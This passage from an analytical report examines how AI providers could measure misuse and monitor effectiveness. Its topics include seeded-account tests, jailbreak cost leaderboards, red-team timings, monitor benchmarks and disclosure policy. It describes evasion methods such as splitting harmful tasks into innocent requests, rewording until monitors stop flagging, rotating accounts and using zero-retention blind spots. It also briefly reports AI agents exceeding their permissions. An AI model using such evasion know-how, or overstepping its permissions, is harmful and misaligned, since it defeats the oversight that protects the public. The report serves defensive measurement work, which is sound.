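OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve, and that small differences in measurement greatly change figures this low. It compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, the same rate as in the jailbreak example. The announcement gives no margins of error, sample sizes or error rates. At ChatGPT's size, a false-positive rate of 0.05% would produce about 400,000 false alarms a week, a third of the number in the headlines. Readers can't check whether OpenAI corrected for this.

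Whether an answer was harmful is also a matter of judgement. When OpenAI had clinicians rate ChatGPT's replies as desirable or undesirable, the clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Reviewers deciding whether an answer about chemistry gave "real help" might agree no more often, and a provider's count of meaningful jailbreaks would depend on which reviewers it used.

Multiplying the number of users by a test's failure rate doesn't give a sound estimate of how many get bad answers when the test consists of hard cases. In OpenAI's test on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, GPT-5 gave compliant answers 91% of the time. Applying the remaining 9% to 1.2 million people would wrongly suggest that about 108,000 a week got a bad answer. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built such tests around cases its models were not yet handling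 well, and that the error rates don't represent average traffic. Jailbreak test results can't be applied to all users either. Davies's team could break every system it tested, but this doesn't mean that every user who tries will succeed, or that many try.

OpenAI's estimates show that a provider can publish a rare-event rate for hundreds of millions of users while acknowledging that the rate is uncertain. A jailbreak rate would be harder to estimate in one respect, because jailbreakers reword their requests until the monitor stops flagging them. The users missing from the count would therefore differ systematically from those in it. By contrast, people in distress are usually not trying to get past a classifier, so the examples reviewers have found are a fair guide to the ones they haven't.

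## Can tests with known attackers supply what live data lacks?

A provider can't easily count the abusers its monitor misses in real traffic, but it can test the monitor with seeded accounts, which authorised testers use to imitate misuse. The tester knows that the account is abusive and when the abuse began, so the provider can count a failure to close it as a miss.

Suppose testers run 30 seeded accounts for two weeks each and the provider catches 24. Its estimated sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 90% using the Wilson method, which suits small samples. The provider could be missing anywhere from one abuser in ten to more than one in three.

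The test also measures how long the provider takes to close abusive accounts, including those of abusers whom live data would miss because nobody has found them. If the provider closes 12 of the 30 accounts within a day of their first abusive act, the one-day closure rate is 40%, with an interval of 25% to 58%. The provider can also calculate the median time to closure, because only six of the 30 accounts remain open. Testers record when the abuse began and when they lost access, and the provider can later add the times of the first flag and the review.

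### Designing a test with 30 accounts

The accounts should cover several kinds of misuse, because a monitor that is good at catching one may be poor at catching another. The 24 catches could break down like this:

| Imitated misuse | Accounts | Caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 10 | 10 | 72% to 100% |
| Hacking | 10 | 9 | 60% to 98% |
| Fraud | 10 | 5 | 24% to 76% |
| All | 30 | 24 | 63% to 90% |

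The overall detection rate of 80% depends on the testers using ten accounts of each kind. If 80% of real abusers were fraudsters, 15% hackers and 5% interested in biological weapons, the same monitor would catch just under 60% of them. The provider should therefore publish the separate rows, even though their intervals are wide.

A dangerous request is also easier to notice when it comes from an account opened that morning than from one with months of ordinary work. The Russian freelancers in Anthropic's report had held their accounts for months before they began work on the drone swarm. To imitate this, testers would have to use half of their accounts for harmless work, starting long before the test. But dividing the accounts among three kinds of misuse and two ages leaves only five for each combination. Even if the provider caught none of the five, its true catch rate for that combination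 could be as high as 43%.

A larger test would narrow the interval, to between 75% and 84% if the provider caught 240 of 300 accounts. But this calculation assumes the accounts are independent, and ten accounts run by the same tester in the same way are not. Suppose three testers run ten accounts each, and the results within each tester's group have a correlation of 0.3. The standard correction divides the sample size by $1 + (10-1)\times 0.3 = 3.7$, so the 30 accounts provide only about as much information as eight independent ones. The interval then runs from 46% to 95%. Thirty testers with one account each would be much better, though harder to recruit.

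The provider's reviewers shouldn't know which accounts belong to testers, or even that a test is under way, because they might work faster or look harder than usual. Only a few people should have the list of test accounts. Testers should also run some harmless accounts that look suspicious, such as a vaccine researcher's or a security consultant's. If the provider closes 3 of 20 of these, it learns something about its false positives that it couldn't learn from counting overturned bans.

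OpenAI now refers some dangerous users to the police, so a convincing seeded account could start a real investigation. To prevent this, someone with the list of seeded accounts would need to check every referral before it leaves the company.

Testers need written permission because their work would otherwise break the provider's rules, and this is an obstacle for outsiders. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that researchers have no safe and reliable way even to tell companies about the jailbreaks they find. Hacking tests should use computers set up for the purpose, and fraud tests should use colleagues who play the victims. In biology, testers could stop at the first useful answer, pass it to a small vetted group and keep no copy. But the monitor would then have less activity to examine than in a real project, so the test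 may understate how often it catches real ones.

In their safety case, Clymer and colleagues suggest motivating testers by paying them large sums for getting past the safeguards, telling them to avoid triggering bans, and making sure they own no shares in the company. The company would also avoid training its safeguards on the testers' requests, except through routine fixes for newly found jailbreaks. Otherwise the safeguards could become better at stopping these testers but not anyone else.

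At least some of a provider's test scripts should come from people who haven't seen its case files. Scripts based on cases the provider has already caught would be realistic, but they would test its monitor only on the kinds of abuse it can already detect.

### Has anyone run such a test?

No one appears to have published results from a test using seeded accounts on a live service, though providers may have run such tests privately. The ban evaluation in the safety case is a related but hypothetical design.

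The UK's AI Security Institute tested biological safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic "end to end" and found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new ways to achieve a universal jailbreak. This shows that skilled testers can get past the safeguards. Measuring how often the companies would have caught them would also require counting the attempts and recording which ones led to a closed account.

For now, the public evidence comes from tests in which researchers know the right answer but don't use real customer accounts.

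### Flagging harm in time

Most misuse-monitoring benchmarks measure whether a monitor flags a harmful conversation. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) also measures when the monitor flags it. The researchers built about 6,200 transcripts of an AI agent at work and tested 17 monitor configurations on them.

In many of the harmful transcripts, the user splits a harmful project into requests that look innocent one at a time. Pramod and colleagues define a "harm window" for each. It opens at $E$, when the agent first commits to doing something harmful, and closes at $O_{\text{exec}}$, when it carries out the overall goal. If $t^*$ is the position of the monitor's first flag, the monitor gets credit only when

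$$E \le t^* \le O_{\text{exec}}$$

One 72-message transcript imitates a scheme to steal employees' passwords. The agent first commits to a harmful step in message 25 and sends the stolen data to the attacker in message 68. A flag on message 1 earns no credit because nothing harmful has happened yet, and a flag on message 71 earns none because the data has already been sent.

The next table shows results for transcripts with split-up projects. Pramod and colleagues set each monitor to flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

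| What the monitor judges | Harmful transcripts flagged at any point | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 78% | 33% |
| The intent of the whole conversation so far | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's latest action, given the conversation so far | 94% | 43% |
| Suspicious passages that a separate step picks out | 93% | 50% |

The scores in the middle column look much better because a flag anywhere gets full credit. The monitor that scores best on this measure ranks last on timing. Nearly all of the lost credit is for flags that came too early.

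For a provider watching its customers, an early flag is often a smaller problem than these scores suggest. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early flags and found that 20 had something harmful before them, although many of the flagged steps were preparatory and caused no harm themselves. When they allowed flags up to four messages early, the scores of five monitors rose by 14 to 27 percentage points. A human reviewer would probably welcome a warning shortly before the harm. But a system that blocks users automatically will stop some of them before there is enough evidence to justify blocking them.

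The 10% false-positive rate is a more serious problem because there are so many harmless conversations. A provider would have to set the monitor to flag far fewer conversations, and it would then catch less misuse. Pramod and colleagues also chose each monitor's timing threshold using the same transcripts they scored it on. When they chose it on separate data, the timing scores for one model's monitors fell by about 12 points on average.

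They also made versions of the transcripts in which the agent refuses the first harmful step. Most of the models they tried as monitors still flagged 28% to 48% of these. Whether these flags are mistakes depends on their purpose. They would be false alarms in a count of people who got harmful help, but an investigator looking for abusive accounts would want to know about a user who keeps asking.

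Another set of transcripts covers prompt injection, in which a malicious instruction hidden in an email or web page takes over the agent. The monitor that judged the intent of the whole conversation barely beat chance at telling these transcripts from harmless ones, while the monitor that judged the agent's latest action separated them almost perfectly. Closing the account in such a case would punish the victim, so a monitor needs to identify who gave the harmful instruction as well as detect the harm.

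All of these transcripts are synthetic. A single AI model wrote the agent's messages and simulated the tools it used, and another model marked where the harm began in the split-up projects. When a different model marked 40 of the transcripts again, the two chose exactly the same message in 67.5% of cases. Pramod and colleagues acknowledge that a good score is no evidence of how well a monitor would catch someone trying to avoid it.

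### Monitors that outsiders can test

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) used an earlier benchmark, BELLS, to compare how well commercial monitoring products and general-purpose AI models recognise harmful prompts. The benchmark included 990 ordinary prompts, ranging from harmless to harmful, and more than 5,000 that disguised such requests with a jailbreak.

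Some of the specialised products missed harmful prompts that were not disguised. LLM Guard detected none of the directly harmful prompts in nine of eleven categories, including malware and weapons of mass destruction. GPT-4, asked only whether a prompt was harmful, detected 97% of the prompts on malware and hacking and all of those on weapons of mass destruction, and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless prompts. Mariaccia and colleagues suspect that the specialised products had learned to recognise known jailbreaks but not harm.

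The models sometimes answered prompts that they had classified as harmful when asked separately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of such prompts, and Mistral Large answered more than half. A provider could therefore prevent some misuse just by having a model check each request before answering it. Newer models have replaced all the models tested, so the particular scores are out of date.

Mariaccia and colleagues could not test the in-house monitors of companies such as Anthropic because outsiders cannot access them, so their results don't show how well the largest providers detect misuse. BELLS also uses single prompts, while providers' offline monitors can look for patterns across an account.

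Attackers can get past a check on single prompts by splitting up a task. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, wrote 50 difficult multiple-choice questions on dangerous biology that safety-trained models tended to refuse. GPT-5 correctly answered 1% of them when asked directly. The best ordinary jailbreak raised this to 19%, and splitting the questions into harmless-looking parts raised it to 51%. Brown and colleagues propose monitors that remember a user's earlier requests. These monitors need a stable account or identifier, which they lack when an attacker keeps changing accounts.

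### What does a jailbreak cost?

The research non-profit FAR.AI tests complete products, including the model's training to refuse and the provider's filters. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried the same jailbreaks on four companies' flagship models in July 2026. They made 1,000 random combinations of 67 known techniques, and an experienced tester chose another 500.

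They call a jailbreak universal if it works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. The safety case's definition is stricter, requiring a universal jailbreak to work on any question. To save money, they first tried each combination on eight requests per area. Those that worked on at least half were tried on 24 requests, and those that passed that round were tried on the full set of 72.

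| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The $58 average is the cost of the random search on Grok 4.5 divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Timm and colleagues also estimate that an attacker who needed only one jailbreak for a particular area, and wanted to be sure that it worked, would spend between $102 and $206 on Grok 4.5 and between $307 and $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. These estimates leave out biology, where the random search found nothing on any of the four models.

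The $14,000 is a lower bound. When 1,000 attempts find nothing, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 (at 95% confidence), and the bound assumes this highest rate. If no such jailbreak exists among the combinations, spending more won't find one. Timm and colleagues give the same $14,200 for every model and area where they found nothing, even though their formula uses each model's own price. The exact ratio between $58 and $14,000 therefore means little. The ranking is more reliable, because it stayed the same when the team varied the assumptions behind their estimates.

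FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), claims more than the results support. It says $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every area, but neither the random search nor the expert found a universal jailbreak for biology on that model.

The leaderboard has several other limits:

- The costs assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software.
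- The tests leave out methods that adjust an attack according to the model's replies, which can be more powerful.
- Nobody checked whether the answers were accurate or how much they would help an attacker.
- The automated graders missed about 24% of the jailbroken answers that human reviewers recognised, so the counts for the weaker models are probably too low.

The cost estimates also leave out the risk of losing an account. In any one area, at most 63 in 1,000 random combinations (about one in 16) worked on Grok 4.5. Each combination takes eight requests to try, so an attacker would on average send more than 120 harmful requests to find one that worked, and about 100 more to confirm it. A monitor with Redwood's 5% chance of flagging each request would almost certainly flag at least one before the attacker finished. So a jailbreak that costs $58 in the test could cost much more on a service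 that quickly closes suspicious accounts. It could also cost less if someone else has already found and shared one.

### How long do experts need?

The AI Security Institute measures how long its experts take to get past a model's safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that the expert effort needed for certain kinds of malicious request differed by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart. Davies, who leads the institute's testing team, described an improvement from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, which is about the same factor.

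The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presents this as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations. That sounds too general, because the figure comes from one pair of models and certain kinds of request. Davies also found that a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks, so a more capable model doesn't automatically have better safeguards. The improvement came from companies that had worked on their safeguards.

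The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's team took about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. This doesn't show that safeguards have weakened since the seven-hour result, because the models differed and the requests may have too.

The AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by December 2025. FAR.AI failed to break Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two results are compatible. Both models came out after that date, and FAR.AI used a fixed list of attacks, while the institute's experts can spend hours adapting to what a model does.

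An expert's six hours of searching also give the provider time to act. If it closed his account within five hours of the first attempt, he would have learned only some of what doesn't work. In another test that The Star describes, the institute's software sent thousands of automated prompts before an unnamed system complied. An account-level monitor should easily detect that activity. A test would therefore be most useful if it measured both how long testers take to succeed and how long the provider takes to close their accounts.

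### Attackers with several accounts

A provider's catch rate for accounts differs from its catch rate for attackers, because one attacker can open several accounts. Suppose the provider catches 80% of seeded accounts before they get useful help, and a real attacker opens five. If the provider judges each account separately, the chance that it catches all five is $0.8^5$, or 33%, so the attacker has a 67% chance of keeping at least one. But if catching one account always leads the provider to the rest, the attacker succeeds only if the provider misses all five, which has a chance of $0.2^5$, or about 0.03%.

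A test that gives each tester one account can't distinguish between stopping a tester and stopping only one of their accounts. Some testers should therefore run several accounts each, with different payment details and internet connections where they can legally arrange this. The provider could then report the share of testers it stopped as well as the share of accounts.

Testers who lose their accounts should also get another attempt, because real attackers learn from being caught. If the provider caught 80% of testers on the first attempt but only 50% on the second, the second figure would better predict how well it catches determined attackers. Testers would need to obtain the new accounts themselves, since real attackers can keep learning partly because accounts are easy to replace.

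In an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave calls account bans weak for now. Anthropic tries to block accounts based in China, but he says everyone he knows there has one. He suggests requiring a minimum deposit instead of identity checks. If banned users lost a $100 deposit, the attacker in the earlier example, who needed 20 accounts at $20 each, would pay $2,400 instead of $400. This would hinder some novices, but it would also hurt honest customers who can't spare $100, and it wouldn't stop anyone who uses a stolen key.

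Attackers can also switch providers. If one provider catches 95% of seeded accounts and another catches 40%, an attacker who knows this will go to the second, and the first provider's good result will do little to protect people from him. FAR.AI's leaderboard is valuable here because it tests companies against the same attacks in the same period. A seeded test could do this too, and could include testers who split one project among several providers so that none of them sees the whole. No company could run that test or interpret its results alone.

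Testers differ from real attackers in ways that can bias results in either direction. They are probably more skilled than most novices, which makes a monitor look worse than it is against ordinary abusers. But they can't buy stolen keys or spend a year preparing, so the monitor may look better than it is against a criminal group or a state. For this reason, failing a test is stronger evidence than passing one. A provider that catches only 5 of 10 testers posing as fraudsters, when they used no special tricks, should expect to miss many real fraudsters. A provider that catches all 10 testers imitating biological misuse has shown only that it can catch people who behave like those testers.

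## How can good figures hide poor protection, and who can check them?

A provider that publishes figures on misuse also decides what goes into them. Even if the provider is honest, all three of Campos's indicators can improve while abusers get as much help as before. A team told to lower the median closure time will naturally start with the easiest accounts to close.

### Better figures, same protection

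The ten closed accounts in the earlier example had a median latency of 9 hours. If the provider also closes 20 spam accounts half an hour after their first message, the median of all 30 falls to half an hour. The share closed within a day rises from 70% to 90%, but the original ten abusers keep their access for as long as before. Anthropic bans so many accounts (11.4 million in six months) that a few hundred hackers could stay active for months without affecting its overall median. A provider can avoid this problem by reporting latency separately for each kind of misuse and including accounts that are still open.

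If a provider logs only severe cases above some threshold, it can easily empty the log by raising the threshold. If "severe" came to mean a confirmed injury or financial loss, the log would omit the Yemeni group's failed rocket test and Anthropic's five biology cases. Campos's fixed number of five cases prevents this, although a provider could still change how it ranks cases. It should therefore keep its criteria fixed for at least a year and, when it changes them, grade the previous year's cases under both versions. For jailbreaks, Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest letting researchers appeal a company's grade to an independent expert. The company's leadership would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and the company would publish how often it overruled one.

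Measured prevalence can fall because the monitor has got worse, as in the earlier example where half of the jailbreakers switched to a technique the classifier rarely caught. A provider should publish the monitor's sensitivity next to the prevalence, and state when and how it was last measured, so that readers don't mistake such a fall for progress.

If a provider loosens its rules, all three indicators can improve, because customers whose requests are now allowed are no longer counted in the severe cases, the list of open accounts or the prevalence estimate. Rerunning a fixed set of test scripts would reveal the change, because testers who repeated last year's hacking script would now keep their accounts.

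A provider can also raise its catch rate by closing every account that looks odd. It should therefore publish the catch rate together with an audit of a random sample of bans. The number of overturned bans is a poor substitute, since a provider can reduce it by making appeals harder.

### Traffic the provider can't examine

Even an honest estimate covers only the traffic that a provider can examine, and the customer's contract determines what traffic that is. The table compares Anthropic's terms as of November 2026, set out in *API and data retention*, with OpenAI's and Google's from the same month and Microsoft's from May.

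| Service | Usual terms | Terms for some large or approved customers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Abuse logs keep prompts and answers for up to 30 days | Logs leave out prompts and answers, except for images that may show child abuse |
| Anthropic API | Traffic to Fable and Mythos models stays for 30 days | Zero retention for other models, though Anthropic may keep flagged exchanges for up to two years |
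| Google Cloud, most Gemini models | Google may log prompts for up to 90 days if classifiers detect suspicious activity | No prompt logging by default for customers with a Master Agreement |
| Microsoft Azure | Microsoft may review a sample of prompts and answers if it detects signs of abuse | No storage or human review, though automated review may continue |

Google keeps logs for 55 days when a small developer uses the Gemini API directly, but it may keep none for a large company on Google Cloud. It logs prompts and answers for the "Cyber Permissive" version of Gemini 4 Argon, but it keeps those logs in the customer's own environment and by default exempts customers with a Master Agreement from human review.

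Automated checks continue under the terms in the right-hand column, and Anthropic keeps its classifiers' results even under zero data retention. A provider can therefore still count flags, but its reviewers can't search unflagged traffic for abuse the monitor missed. Microsoft warns customers that its detection may be less accurate without human review.

OpenAI's older checks for zero-retention customers can also miss an attack split into innocent-looking requests, because they evaluate each exchange individually.

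OpenAI has since reserved the right to put particular customers on stricter terms for some models. Under one arrangement, it stores their content encrypted, and automated systems can review flagged exchanges and a sample of requests. Estimating how common misuse is requires a sample, but OpenAI's staff may not read the content unless the law requires it, so they can't use it to measure how often the automated reviewer is wrong. Another arrangement lets staff read flagged content when OpenAI needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI must first notify the customer in writing, which is fair to honest businesses but also gives anyone misusing the model time to stop or move elsewhere.

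Developers may see even less of what happens on a cloud partner's service. Microsoft does not make Azure customers' prompts available to OpenAI, so OpenAI can't include those customers in an estimate based on reviewing prompts. Google Cloud generally leaves prompt logging off by default for partner and open-weight models. However, it logs all traffic to Claude Fable, Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna models for up to 30 days, unless the developer has approved an exemption. The same rule applies to recent versions of Claude Opus only when customers use them in Anthropic's programme for verified security professionals, presumably because that programme allows more dangerous requests. Ordinary Opus customers on Google Cloud therefore get less monitoring than the ones Anthropic has vetted, even though almost all of the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved Opus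 and the company's other less capable models.

The companies' terms also seem to conflict. Google requires customers who want Fable 5 to share their prompts and answers with Anthropic, but according to Anthropic's page, the retained data stays in the cloud provider's environment. Both could be true if Anthropic's tools search the data where Google stores it. Still, an outsider can't tell from the terms whether a figure Anthropic publishes would include these customers.

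Providers have an even harder time seeing the users behind a business customer. OpenAI makes customers with reduced logging responsible for ensuring that their own users follow OpenAI's rules. A bank may do this carefully, but a reseller who earns money from every request has little reason to. Stolen keys also hide misuse, because a thief's requests come under the key owner's contract, and any zero data retention terms in it apply to those requests too.

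A provider should state what share of its users each estimate covers. Suppose it finds 1,000 users who got meaningful jailbroken answers but can examine only 60% of its users. The total is about 1,670 if the problem is equally common among the rest, and 3,000 if it is three times as common. The users it can't examine could also be safer than average, because providers approve many of these customers individually.

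### Where do blocked users go?

A low misuse figure at one provider may mean that misusers have moved to another service. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others, but it gives no data on how many do. In one documented case, Zhipu switched from Fable to an older Claude model and a competitor's best model.

Suppose the number of users getting harmful help from one provider falls from 1,000 to 400 a month. If 450 of the other 600 now get the same help from another company or an open-weight model, the provider reports a 60% fall, but the total number of people getting that help has fallen by 15%.

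Providers could measure part of this by comparing the payment details or network addresses of users they have banned to see how many turned up at other providers, although privacy law might restrict sharing this data. Nobody keeps central logs for open-weight models that people run on their own machines, so researchers would have to rely on sources such as seized computers, court records and malware that calls a local model, all of which overrepresent people who got caught.

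Campos wanted to know how much easier it is to misuse open models than closed ones. Davies's finding that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise answers only part of this, because a weaker model may give less useful help once someone has broken its safeguards. A fuller comparison would give the same task to three groups of novices. One group would use a hosted model with its normal monitoring and bans, another would use an open-weight model without safeguards, and the third would work without AI as a baseline. For biology, the task would have to be harmless but need similar skills.

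Suppose 20% of the first group get past the hosted model's safeguards, and 60% of those complete the task, which is 12% of the whole group. Everyone in the second group gets answers from the weaker open-weight model, but only 10% complete the task. The hosted model is then slightly more dangerous per person, despite its safeguards. If faster account closure halves the share of the first group who get useful answers, the hosted model's figure drops to 6% and the open-weight model becomes the more dangerous one. If a new open-weight model raises the second group's figure to 30%, it will be much more dangerous than the hosted model, whether the hosted model's figure is 12% or 6%.

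The comparison must also include how many people choose each route, since a 10% success rate among 5,000 people is worse than 12% among 50. The success rate and the number of people are both likely to differ by type of misuse, as Campos guessed, so researchers would have to run the experiment separately for, say, fraud and biology. They would also have to repeat it as models improve.

### What outside researchers can report

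Readers of a company's public report can compare its totals with those in earlier reports, but they can't recalculate them. Independent ratings of safety practices don't fill this gap. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 Safety Index, in which a panel of experts gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment. Meta got a D+ and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, got a D−. These grades reflect a company's procedures and don't measure how many abusers it misses.

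Researchers who report a jailbreak can measure how long the company takes to fix it by retesting it themselves, without relying on the company's data. However, secrecy agreements often prevent them from publishing the result. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026 that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report jailbreaks. For jailbreaks that help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, both companies require researchers to join a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed.

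Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 has better terms. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. But Anthropic doesn't pay for submissions, and it has no equivalent for biology.

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability reporting programmes. Google explains that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, and it relies on reporting buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Barton-Cooper says he emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response.

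The two propose an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. It would grade each jailbreak, alert all affected companies at the same time, and publish the frequency, severity and time to fix for each model. Time to fix would be the most reliable of these, because it doesn't depend on the company's own monitor. The number of reports could rise simply because the clearinghouse paid larger bounties. The company would still have to search its own logs to learn how many customers had used a jailbreak before the fix.

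### Laws, auditors and embedded evaluators

Regulators can demand records that companies would not volunteer, but they have recently focused much of their attention on AI agents that exceeded their permissions. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

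According to The Decoder, Anthropic supported transparency bills including Illinois's SB 315, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says such laws are no longer enough. He wants mandatory testing by qualified third parties for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and a government agency with the power to block dangerous models. Such testing could show how easily a model's safeguards fail. It would not show how quickly the provider closes accounts unless it included accounts on the live service.

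In the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to have internal controls, a team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the results. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the commitments, which include monitoring the "capabilities and alignment" of the companies' models and preventing the models from hacking other systems. The auditor assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". None of the four commitments mentions customers, though a company could interpret this wording as including the monitoring of its customers. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing.

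Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company, have better access to its records. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the first such arrangement. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question.

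However, METR can't access customer data, which rules out most direct checks on misuse monitoring. It can't search unflagged accounts for missed abusers or read an account's traffic to find out when the abuse began. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is doing work closer to misuse by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. But it has less access than METR and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

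OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its evaluators. According to a passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the first assessments focus on models "during training and internal use", so they don't cover misuse by customers. The evaluators get access to some monitoring systems, and a later phase could extend their work to monitors of API traffic. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the access Altman promised.

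The companies also choose their evaluators and may pay them. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund an evaluation by Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

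Access is of limited use without time to read the material. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) recalls that the outside researchers who investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident had six days on site in total. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, and one researcher wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident". An auditor given a month of API traffic would have the same problem.

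An auditor could check many misuse figures without reading customers' prompts. The auditor could recruit the testers, keep the list of seeded accounts secret from the provider's monitoring team, and calculate the catch rate and closure times independently. The auditor could also verify review and enforcement times for other accounts using records of when the provider flagged and closed them, since those records contain no conversations.

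Prevalence is harder to audit, because somebody has to read the exchanges. The auditor could choose users at random for the provider's reviewers to examine, which would stop the provider from picking easy cases. To test the reviewers, the auditor could add invented cases to their queue. If the reviewers recognised 45 of 50 invented abusive cases, they would probably miss about a tenth of the real abuse they read. The invented cases would need to look like real ones, or the reviewers would learn to spot them.

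### Objections to measuring and publishing

Privacy is a serious objection to keeping traffic for review. OpenAI points out that retention can conflict with a customer's security obligations or its promises to the people it serves. In a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic accepted that its 30-day retention rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow. It still considered the rule essential for detecting attacks that span several requests.

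A provider can't sample the traffic of zero-retention customers, but it can give testers accounts with the same terms and see how many it catches. This would show how much worse detection is when the provider keeps no data. OpenAI could test its automated system for zero-retention customers this way and publish the catch rate without revealing anything about real customers.

The labor required is a better argument against monthly prevalence estimates than against measurement in general. In the earlier example, reviewing 100,000 unflagged users took about 17,000 hours. Having 30 testers each run one seeded account full-time for two weeks would take 2,400 hours, about a seventh as much. A provider could run this test twice a year and estimate prevalence once a year.

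Legal risk may deter companies from measuring misuse more than the cost of reviewers does. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that developers may avoid documenting risks because the records could help plaintiffs prove negligence. An estimate that 1,000 users got dangerous help last month would be such a record. Voluntary publication therefore favours companies that avoid looking for problems. This is a good reason to require the same figures from every large provider.

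Detailed figures could also help attackers. If a provider reported that it catches 95% of hackers but only 40% of fraudsters, and takes three days to close a typical fraud account, criminals would know which provider to use and roughly how long an account would last. As with published jailbreaks, less capable criminals would gain the most, because skilled groups can already learn much of this by testing accounts.

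Delaying publication reduces this danger. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let researchers describe jailbreaks in general terms once they have been fixed or a set waiting period has passed. A provider could likewise publish its catch rates six months late and in broad bands, while giving a regulator the exact figures immediately. It should never publish the thresholds that trigger a flag, because an attacker could then stay just below them.
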